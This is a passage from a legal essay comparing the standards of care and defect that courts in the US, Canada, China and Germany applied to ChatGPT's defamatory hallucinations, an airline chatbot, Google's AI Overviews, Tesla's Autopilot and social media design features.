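The remaining ground was fault. Cason classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, and she found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* quotes her as writing that the company's warnings "negate any possibility" of such a finding. Walters had argued that a company that constantly tells users its product invents things knows it is spreading falsehoods,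 like a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by admitting that it may be untrue. This argument has some force because the warnings prove that OpenAI knew of the general problem, but actual malice concerns the particular statement.

Cason then held that Walters would have lost even under ordinary negligence, because he had no evidence of "what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed" or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination" (false output that a model presents as fact) and described its efforts as industry-leading. Walters offered no expert to rebut him.

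That part of the ruling had little argument behind it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes OpenAI's motion as resting on the lack of a defamatory statement, of actual malice and of recoverable damages. Walters's brief asserted that OpenAI had not even argued it was free of negligence, and that a jury ordinarily decides the question. He brought nothing to support the point, apparently because he thought it was safe. Judges elsewhere have more reason to depart from a ruling when one side barely contested the issue.

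### Releasing a model that is known to err

Walters mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would amount to strict liability. She seems right, since newspapers also know that they will print some errors.

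Releasing a flawed model could still be negligent. A company that skipped testing for false accusations, or ignored a cheap fix, would have done more than release a model it knew could make mistakes. Walters named no such failure. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic had urged Cason to reject both parties' "all-or-nothing" positions and consider whether a different design would have prevented the false statement.

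Riehl's session suggests one possible precaution. ChatGPT had already replied, correctly, that it could not open the link, and if it had given the same reply to his later requests, it would not have accused Walters of anything. An expert witness would need to address whether OpenAI could have made the model that consistent in 2023, at a reasonable cost and without also making it refuse things it could do. With expert testimony on this point, Walters might have got past this part of the ruling, although he would still have lost on damages.

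### Is it enough to lead the industry?

Cason gave weight to evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. That is hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*, where Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. The difference is partly due to defamation law, under which Cason measured OpenAI against the skill that "members of its profession" normally exercise. That test is closer to the customary standard for doctors than to the ordinary reasonable-person test. A judge in a suicide case would have no obvious reason to hold OpenAI to this standard for publishers.

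The evidence also differed, because the barge owners in *The T.J. Hooper* identified a missing precaution, radios, and Walters identified none. The *Walters* ruling is therefore better authority for the rule that plaintiffs must prove a missing precaution than for the idea that an industry leader is safe from liability.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who also criticised the *Garcia* ruling, thinks the case against OpenAI was terrible and the company deserved to win, but he doubts that industry practice is a good measure of reasonable care. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. He also expects costly disputes about what the industry is and about whether a defendant should have adopted a newer method that works better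 than the prevailing one, which is the question Hand asked about radios.

"Industry-leading" also compares a company's effort only with that of its rivals, so a jury can't learn from it how many errors remained or what it would have cost to remove more of them. Those figures can change quickly. Zeller's *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements* describes a test that the startup Oumi ran for the New York Times on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Across 4,326 searches, the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The test used short factual questions, so these are not rates of false accusation. But if errors can fall from 15% to 9% in four months, a company that kept using the older model would need a good reason, even if its competitors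 had also kept their older models.

### An airline that had to answer for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a customer won a negligence claim over a chatbot's false answer. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within days, but got no refund.

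Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated the chatbot's false statement as negligent misrepresentation. That tort lets people recover a purely financial loss if they reasonably relied on a careless statement by a party that owed them a duty of care. Air Canada owed that duty because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

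Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not identify any test or safeguard that it should have used. The airline had not told him what kind of system the chatbot was. With no evidence of care, the wrong answer was in practice enough to establish breach. In Georgia, the lack of evidence about precautions counted against the plaintiff. The plaintiff formally had the burden of proof in both places.

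The tribunal's informality may explain some of this. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the award was C$812.02 including interest and fees. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Still, Hand's formula would support the result. Air Canada wrote its own refund policy, so it could have checked the chatbot's refund answers against a single page at little cost. OpenAI has no such page for everything people ask ChatGPT. A deployer whose chatbot answers questions about its own business therefore has much less excuse for errors than the developer of a general-purpose model.

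### Hangzhou and the average developer

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a result close to Cason's but described the necessary precautions in more detail. In June 2025 a user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the chatbot described a campus inaccurately. It then offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer proved wrong, and eventually suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The judges held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal capacity to make one and the company had not used the chatbot to convey any intention of its own.

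The judges then had to choose between strict liability and fault. Zhejiang's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报, reports why they chose fault in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). Chinese regulations classify generative AI as a service, it has no specific purpose to check its quality against, and its text is not usually highly dangerous. Providers also cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates, and the judges thought strict liability might hold back the industry.

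CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes the resulting duty of care. Providers must strictly review output for content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty of result, so generating such content is enough to establish fault. For accuracy, providers must take the technical measures usual in the industry and bring reliability up to the market average. The judges thought that checking every answer was technically infeasible. The defendant had used several layers of guardrails and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. It had also completed the security filings the state requires.

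This standard is lower than the one OpenAI's evidence met in Georgia, where the expert described the company as ahead of its industry. However, the Hangzhou judges required more from services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, which would cover many of the uses at issue in the American suits over suicides. The Hangzhou plaintiff could not prove that he had missed a chance to apply, so he had not shown any harm and, like Walters, would have lost anyway.

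### Munich and liability without fault

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google over two AI Overviews about a pair of publishing companies. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overviews appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and a page it cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

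The court granted most of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop issued before any full trial. Under German law, a claimant normally has to prove intent or negligence to win damages for an injury like this, but an injunction requires only that the defendant caused an unlawful interference and may repeat it. The judges therefore did not decide whether Google had been negligent.

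The judges had to decide whether the statements in Google's AI Overviews were Google's own. An ordinary search engine in Germany has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it points to pages that others wrote. The judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, which present conclusions in their own words and in this case included claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms behind them. The judges added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the claims.

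The court gave little weight to Google's right to free expression because the statements came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs. Cason, by contrast, had given OpenAI the full constitutional protection of a publisher.

Google said in June that it would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Other German courts have taken a similar approach. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different statutes, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

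### Warnings, error reduction and correction after notice

| Decision | Warnings | Error reduction | Correction after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* (summary judgment) | Helped to defeat the claim | The steps a reasonable publisher would take; the plaintiff must prove a shortfall | No duty stated |
| *Moffatt* (small-claims decision) | A correct page elsewhere on the site was no defence | Reasonable care for accuracy, with no measures named | No duty stated |
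| Hangzhou (final judgment) | Required, in a conspicuous place, with specific alerts where personal safety or property is at stake | The industry's usual measures, and more in sensitive fields | No duty reported for inaccurate answers |
| Munich (preliminary injunction) | Users' ability to check the links was no defence | Irrelevant to an injunction | Google must compare the overview with its sources, at the latest after a complaint |

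Warnings counted for so much in Georgia because the case's only reader had seen them. The person a chatbot defames is usually not its user, so a disclaimer protects that person only if it makes the user doubt the answer. The Munich judges considered a feature that anyone might read. They compared it to a newspaper headline, for which German law holds a publisher responsible even if the article would correct the impression. The overview made a complete statement and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. Zeller cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that showed a summary, so the judges were probably right about how people read.

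AEI praises Cason's ruling for encouraging companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. Warnings are much cheaper, though, and Goldman observes that there is little point in bringing these claims if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. Inforrm, a media-law blog, asks whether judges will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust AI systems more. The Hangzhou approach handles this better because it considers where the notice appears and requires a more pointed one when the stakes are high. Under this approach, a company relying on a notice must be able to prove what users saw, which is presumably why Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advises providers to keep dated versions of their warnings.

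Courts have been least clear about what a company must do after someone reports an error. In February 2023, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the system, but this was too late to help Moffatt. The Hangzhou judges did not treat it as a breach when the chatbot kept repeating that the campus existed after the user had corrected it, stopping only when he gave it information from the university's own website.

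Notice mattered much only in the Munich case. The judges thought that a duty to check a particular overview might begin only when someone complains, but the publishers had complained both by email and through Google's online form. Google had not compared the text with its sources, and a similar overview appeared eight days after the first complaint. Later overviews stated that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious firm, so Google could evidently correct the error.

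In Georgia, Walters complained in his brief that an OpenAI witness would not say whether the company had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the story about him. The point did not help him, and he lost the chance of punitive damages because he had not requested a retraction. A plaintiff would have a much stronger negligence claim if they had complained, recorded the chatbot repeating the false answer afterward, and named a workable fix.

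## What standard do juries apply to automated driving?

Mark Walters lost partly because he could not name a precaution that OpenAI had failed to take, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* named several. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay them about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The jurors decided whether the car was defective, not whether Tesla was negligent, and much of the argument since then has been about how far the two questions differ.

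### The crash on Card Sound Road

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The cruise control held the car to 45 mph off highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

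Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car's software had registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. During those three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often got around a lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Autopilot had already locked him out once on the drive that ended in the crash.

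### The tests for a defect

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, reports that Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim and found enough evidence to try the design claim. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, says the trial was only about strict liability, which left the jury to decide design defect and failure to warn.

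Florida's standard jury instruction on design defects joins the risk-utility test and the consumer-expectation test with "or", so a plaintiff can win on either. The consumer-expectation test covers intended uses and any others the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Jurors must also consider the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product, though they need not treat it as decisive. This gives industry practice a larger role than it has in Pennsylvania, where *Sullivan v. Werner* kept evidence of it out of a design-defect trial.

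### The precautions Tesla left out

The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like the one in this case. Tesla's own manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, had recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond. Cadillac's Super Cruise already had a geofence, which let it work only in approved places.

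In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had a geofence. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which made a restriction more necessary. Tesla relied on Society of Automotive Engineers guidance that the driver decides when and where to use a system like Autopilot.

The tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was in a similar position, since one line carried radios and the others did not. Tesla's distinction between hands-on and hands-free systems is a reasonable answer to that comparison. Its argument that a geofence did not suit a camera-based system is less convincing, because the cruise control already held the car to 45 mph off highways, so the software evidently had some way to tell road types apart. Tesla's objection that the plaintiffs never showed a geofence would make driving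 safer overall is harder to answer. If Autopilot helps most drivers on country roads, switching it off there could cause more crashes than it prevents.

The plaintiffs' second complaint was that the car monitored McGee's hands and not his eyes. Tesla points out that the car sensed his hands on the wheel for the final 20 seconds. This helps Tesla show that he was in control, but it also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, because he was looking for his phone at the time. Tesla says only four models in 2019 watched the driver with a camera. But Moore also proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements, which would not require a camera. Cummings thought the remedy in a later Tesla recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day.

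This seems to be the plaintiffs' best theory. Tesla already recorded the lockouts, so it had information about this particular driver, much as OpenAI allegedly had 377 flagged messages from Adam Raine. The plaintiffs could also say what Tesla should have done with that information.

The plaintiffs' case on braking was much weaker. Tesla says automatic braking in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects elsewhere would have caused collisions by stopping cars for nonexistent hazards. Its tests of top-rated 2019 cars found none that could have avoided the crash. Tesla also says the car registered the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background to collect data and cannot steer or brake. Cummings could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed or Autopilot had suppressed it.

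The weakness of one theory could matter a great deal on appeal. Tesla argues that if the evidence was insufficient for any one of the theories, the court must order a new trial, because nobody can tell which of them the jurors accepted.

### The name and the marketing

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee that not watching the road is dangerous, because every driver knows this. Bloom thought that the jury instead had to consider whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and that reasonable people could disagree about that.

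The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla encouraged such reliance. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. A partly staged Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

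There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but that he expected it to brake for a parked car. Under Florida law, a warning's inadequacy normally cannot have caused an injury if the user never read the warning, and McGee had not read the manual. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had made the manual hard to find by providing it only on the touchscreen.

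Musk's statements also mattered because the consumer-expectation test concerns what an ordinary consumer would expect. Bloom therefore let jurors hear what Musk had said about Autopilot in general, whether or not McGee had heard it. Her ruling excluded predictions about fully self-driving cars, but Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers used some anyway. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that Bloom criticised the plaintiffs for taking statements out of context.

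### Who caused the crash?

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and Moore agreed that people also ran that stop sign without Autopilot. Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and to survive summary judgment they did not have to rule out every possibility that McGee would have crashed without it.

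A hospital employee using the triage model might be inattentive in the same way, and similar reasoning would apply. If a system's design predictably leads people to stop checking it, their failure to check does not automatically clear the designer. Marquette Law School's commentary raises the question of how far a company must go to make a product foolproof. In *Benavides*, the jurors put most of the fault on the careless driver and still held the maker liable.

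### The dispute over the crash data

Jurors also heard much about the car's record of the crash. According to the plaintiffs, the Model S sent the record to Tesla shortly after the impact, Tesla maintained for years that it did not have the record, and a specialist they hired then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied a cover-up, writing in its motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that no relevant data was deleted or corrupted, and that Bloom had found neither bad faith nor prejudice to the plaintiffs.

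According to Tesla, Bloom eventually held that this evidence could not support punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla has asked for a new trial partly on this ground. The objection has some force, because what a company does with data after a crash is weak evidence of whether the car's design was dangerous beforehand. Tesla also quotes Cummings, a witness, telling the press that the jury had understood punitive damages as a response to the cover-up. This was her impression, since she was not on the jury.

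### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury assessed compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed

0.33 × $59,000,000 = $19,470,000 for Benavides Leon's death

0.33 × $70,000,000 = $23,100,000 for Angulo's injuries

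which comes to $42,570,000. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, none of which falls on McGee, for a total of $242,570,000. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had refused.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Three times Tesla's own share is $127.71 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award intact. Bloom used the full figure. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports that the two sides also disagreed about the meaning of a deal they had made on this limit.

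Jurors had to judge Tesla's conduct to decide punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such damages, and its Supreme Court has compared the required recklessness to that of manslaughter. This standard is far higher than ordinary negligence, which a strict liability verdict does not by itself establish. The Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability.

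### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, in case No. 26-10858. News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026.

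Business groups made the broadest argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) filed in July. They argue that a manufacturer should not be liable for leaving out features that were not industry custom, that ordinary consumers did not expect and that might have made the car less safe. They also think the verdict creates a perverse incentive. The plaintiffs argued only that a car with Autopilot needs a geofence and a driver-facing camera, so Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all.

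The plaintiffs' lawyers had answered much of this before the trial. They said they were not demanding a perfect car, only a much less deadly one that Tesla could easily have made, and that the 2017 safety recommendation showed a road restriction was feasible. On their theory, the incentive argument also leaves out Autopilot's effect on McGee. He expected the car to stop because it had Autopilot, so it makes sense to ask for safeguards on Autopilot and not on a car without it.

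Applied as a general rule, the business groups' position would be hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*, and it would go further than Florida's instruction to "consider" the state of the art. A narrower version is more persuasive. If a feature is rare and has side effects, plaintiffs should have to show that adding it would have reduced harm overall. Under that version, the proposal to suspend repeat offenders would be much stronger than the proposal for wider automatic braking.

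The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. A federal court applying Florida law normally follows such a decision unless it has good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. The Eleventh Circuit could also uphold the liability verdict and reduce the punitive damages to the cap Tesla argues for.

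The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

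### The trials Tesla won in California

Insurance Journal wrote that earlier suits over Tesla's self-driving features had ended without a trial, but Tesla won two trials in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected the claims of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street in 2019 while Autopilot was on. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. In October a Riverside County jury voted nine to three that a Model 3 that had left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a tree had no manufacturing defect. The crash killed the driver, Micah Lee, and severely injured his two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

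Differences between the states' legal tests probably do not explain the results. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, jurors decide whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". This test is very close to Florida's consumer-expectation test.

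The evidence differed more. In Miami, both sides agreed that Autopilot was at least partly engaged, and the plaintiffs could show what the car had registered before the impact. They also had a record of 23 lockouts, the highway safety agency's criticism of Autopilot's controls, and the recall that followed, which came after both California verdicts. Tesla had warned Hsu, who was driving, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never used the car. The Riverside jurors were asked about a manufacturing defect, not the system's design. Three trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

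Other cases have settled before a jury could decide them. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a Model X in 2018, as their trial was about to begin in April 2024. The *Special Verdict Form* in that case contains questions about both what was "reasonable under the circumstances" and consumer expectations, so those jurors might have addressed care and defect separately. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez in 2023, when a Model S hit a fire engine in California, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Tesla misrepresented Autopilot. The terms are confidential.

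### When the car is the driver

If software does all the driving, there is no human driver to share the blame, as McGee did when he was assigned 67% of it. In an early lawsuit, *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), the plaintiff tried to treat the car like the driver. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco in December 2017 when he collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that had a backup driver in the seat. The car belonged to Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. According to Nilsson's complaint, the Bolt began to change lanes, he rode forward, and it veered back and knocked him down. GM said the Bolt returned to its own lane because the gap in the next lane had closed, and Nilsson then moved into the Bolt's lane and touched its side.

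Nilsson claimed only negligence, and he pleaded that the vehicle itself had driven negligently, not that GM had designed or tested it badly. GM settled in 2018, so no court ruled on this theory. It would appeal to victims because they would not have to trace the software's error to a careless human decision, as the patient in the triage example must. A company would be liable for its software's driving much as an employer is liable for an employee's, and jurors would only have to decide whether the car drove as a careful person would have.

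### One crash, three yardsticks

A court could compare a driverless car with a careful human driver, look at the average safety record of the whole fleet, or ask whether a safer design was feasible. These standards can lead to different results for the same crash.

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 25 mph when a man steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. A careful human driver would take about 1.5 seconds to react, need nearly 26 metres to stop, and hit him at about 20 mph. The taxi's software takes 1.2 seconds to react, and the taxi hits him at about 13 mph. The company had finished but not installed an update that reacts in half a second, which would have let the taxi stop in about 15 metres. The company's fleet injures 60% fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets.

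Suppose that another taxi in the fleet drives into a trailer parked across the road in broad daylight. Any careful driver would have stopped. The company's engineers know of several changes that would have prevented the crash, but each would cause more injuries elsewhere by making taxis brake unnecessarily.

| Yardstick | Man behind the van | Trailer across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human driver | Pass: a person would have hit him harder | Fail: a person would have stopped |
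| Fleet's average record | Pass: 60% fewer injuries per mile | Pass: the same average applies |
| Safer feasible design | Fail: the update would have prevented the collision | Pass: the known fixes would do more harm than good |

The human-driver standard is the easiest for jurors to use, and it gives a pedestrian the same protection whether a person or a machine is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a version of it to vehicle approval, requiring vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But the standard may be too low for a machine that can react faster than any person. In the example, the man behind the van would lose his case even though the company could have protected him by installing its update.

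A fleet's average safety record is useful evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the road. It is a weak defense against an injured person's claim, since a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for a careless operation. Averages are also easy to distort. Before the Key Largo crash, Tesla published a report that purported to show that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. Drivers use such systems mostly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile, so a fair comparison has to cover similar roads. The law professor Mark Geistfeld has nonetheless proposed that a carmaker would satisfy its duty to design a reasonably safe car if testing before sale showed that the car was, on average, at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

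The safer-design standard, a version of the risk-utility test, is the most expensive for a victim to use because proving that a better design was feasible requires expert witnesses and usually the company's internal records. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had both after four years of litigation.

Under the consumer-expectation test, which none of these measures captures, a company's own promises can raise the standard it must meet. If a taxi company advertises that its cars can stop for anything, a Florida jury could hold it to that promise even where a careful human driver would have crashed.

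## What standard do juries apply to recommendation and matching algorithms?

Tesla's software failed to stop the car in *Benavides*, but in the trials over social media and Uber, the software mostly did what the company had built it to do. Instagram kept a child scrolling, and Uber's risk model gave a ride a high risk score before the driver assaulted his passenger. Jurors in those trials had to judge a company's choice to run an automated system on the public, and they saw some of what the company knew about the risks. These verdicts are among the best available guides to how a jury might judge the release of a chatbot.

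### How Judge Kuhl separated design from content

In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on a group of suits coordinated as JCCP 5255. Minors and their parents alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted young users, who then developed depression and eating disorders and harmed themselves. The companies had filed a demurrer, so Kuhl assumed the allegations were true.

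Judge Kuhl dismissed the four product liability claims. She reasoned that the tests for a design defect assume a static thing with a known purpose, such as a lawn mower. A grandmother may use Facebook only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers, and the algorithm adapts to each of them. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had built the harmful features deliberately, so Kuhl thought a jury should examine what the companies did. She let the negligence claim proceed, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the dangers. The Los Angeles jurors therefore had to decide whether the companies were careless, which the strict liability claims in *Benavides* did not require. Judge Conway later took a different view of Character.AI, which she treated as a product for claims about the app's design.

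Kuhl readily found a duty of care, which California law presumes much as the Restatement does. She relied on *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), in which a company that could track its rental scooters through an app owed a duty to a pedestrian who tripped over one. The plaintiffs' allegations about foreseeability were stronger, because they said the companies intended the heavy use and knew from their own research that it endangered minors. For example, they alleged that in a 2018 Snap study of "Streaks", which reward friends for messaging each other daily, some users called the stress of keeping a Streak going "intolerable".

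Section 230 forbids holding a platform liable for what its users post, so Kuhl had to separate claims about a platform's design from claims about its content. She drew on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which a federal appeals court let parents sue over the deaths of two boys in a speeding car. One of the boys had used a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed, and the court reasoned that Snap could have made its app safer without altering anything its users posted. On the same reasoning, Kuhl allowed claims over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications at night, appearance filters, rewards for frequent use, and settings that helped children hide their accounts from their parents. She compared these features to the physical material of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, as opposed to the sonnets. Section 230 did bar claims that posts glorifying thinness had caused eating disorders.

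The comparison works better for some features than for others. A notification at 2 a.m. can disrupt a child's sleep whatever its content, but an endless feed holds people only if they want to see what is in it. Kuhl answered that a platform is not immune merely because the harm would not have happened without someone else's post. That seems right as law, but it leaves jurors to work out how much of the harm came from the scrolling and how much from the posts. A company could help answer that by showing two groups of teenagers the same posts, with an endless feed for only one group. The difference in their hours of use would measure the effect of the endless feed, but not how much the extra hours contributed to depression.

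### What the K.G.M. jury had to decide

K.G.M. said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl denied summary judgment on her claims to Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert witness, Bagot, had concluded that such features can cause the kind of harm she described. Kuhl also refused Meta's request for separate rulings on 20 particular injuries, features and warnings, because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of a whole claim.

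On failure to warn, Meta argued that no warning would have helped, since K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. McGee had not read his Tesla manual either. But K.G.M.'s expert proposed large, prominent warnings, and nobody disputed that her mother first heard of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*. Her mother testified that, had she known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". This is not strong evidence, because a parent can easily believe it after the harm, but Kuhl thought jurors should weigh it.

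Under the jury instructions, quoted in a critical commentary by the think tank AEI, the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, could not be liable for allowing other people's content on their platforms or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could be liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's "design or operation". So although recommendation algorithms were central to the original complaint, the verdict concerns the features that kept K.G.M. watching, not the algorithms' choice of posts.

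The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven questions about Meta, and jurors answered yes to all of them. Two dealt with negligence: whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five dealt with warnings. Jurors decided whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous for minors using it in a foreseeable way, whether it should have realised that users would not see the danger, and whether it failed to warn them adequately. They also decided whether a "reasonable platform designer or operator" would have given a warning, and whether the lack of one was a substantial factor in the harm.

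The phrase "reasonable platform designer or operator" adapts the ordinary reasonable-person test to the defendant's business. The form had no question about what other platforms did, so the standard was not the customary one for doctors or the one Judge Cason applied to OpenAI as a publisher. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, proof that rivals did the same would not have settled whether the defendant was negligent.

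### Causation, damages and the split of fault

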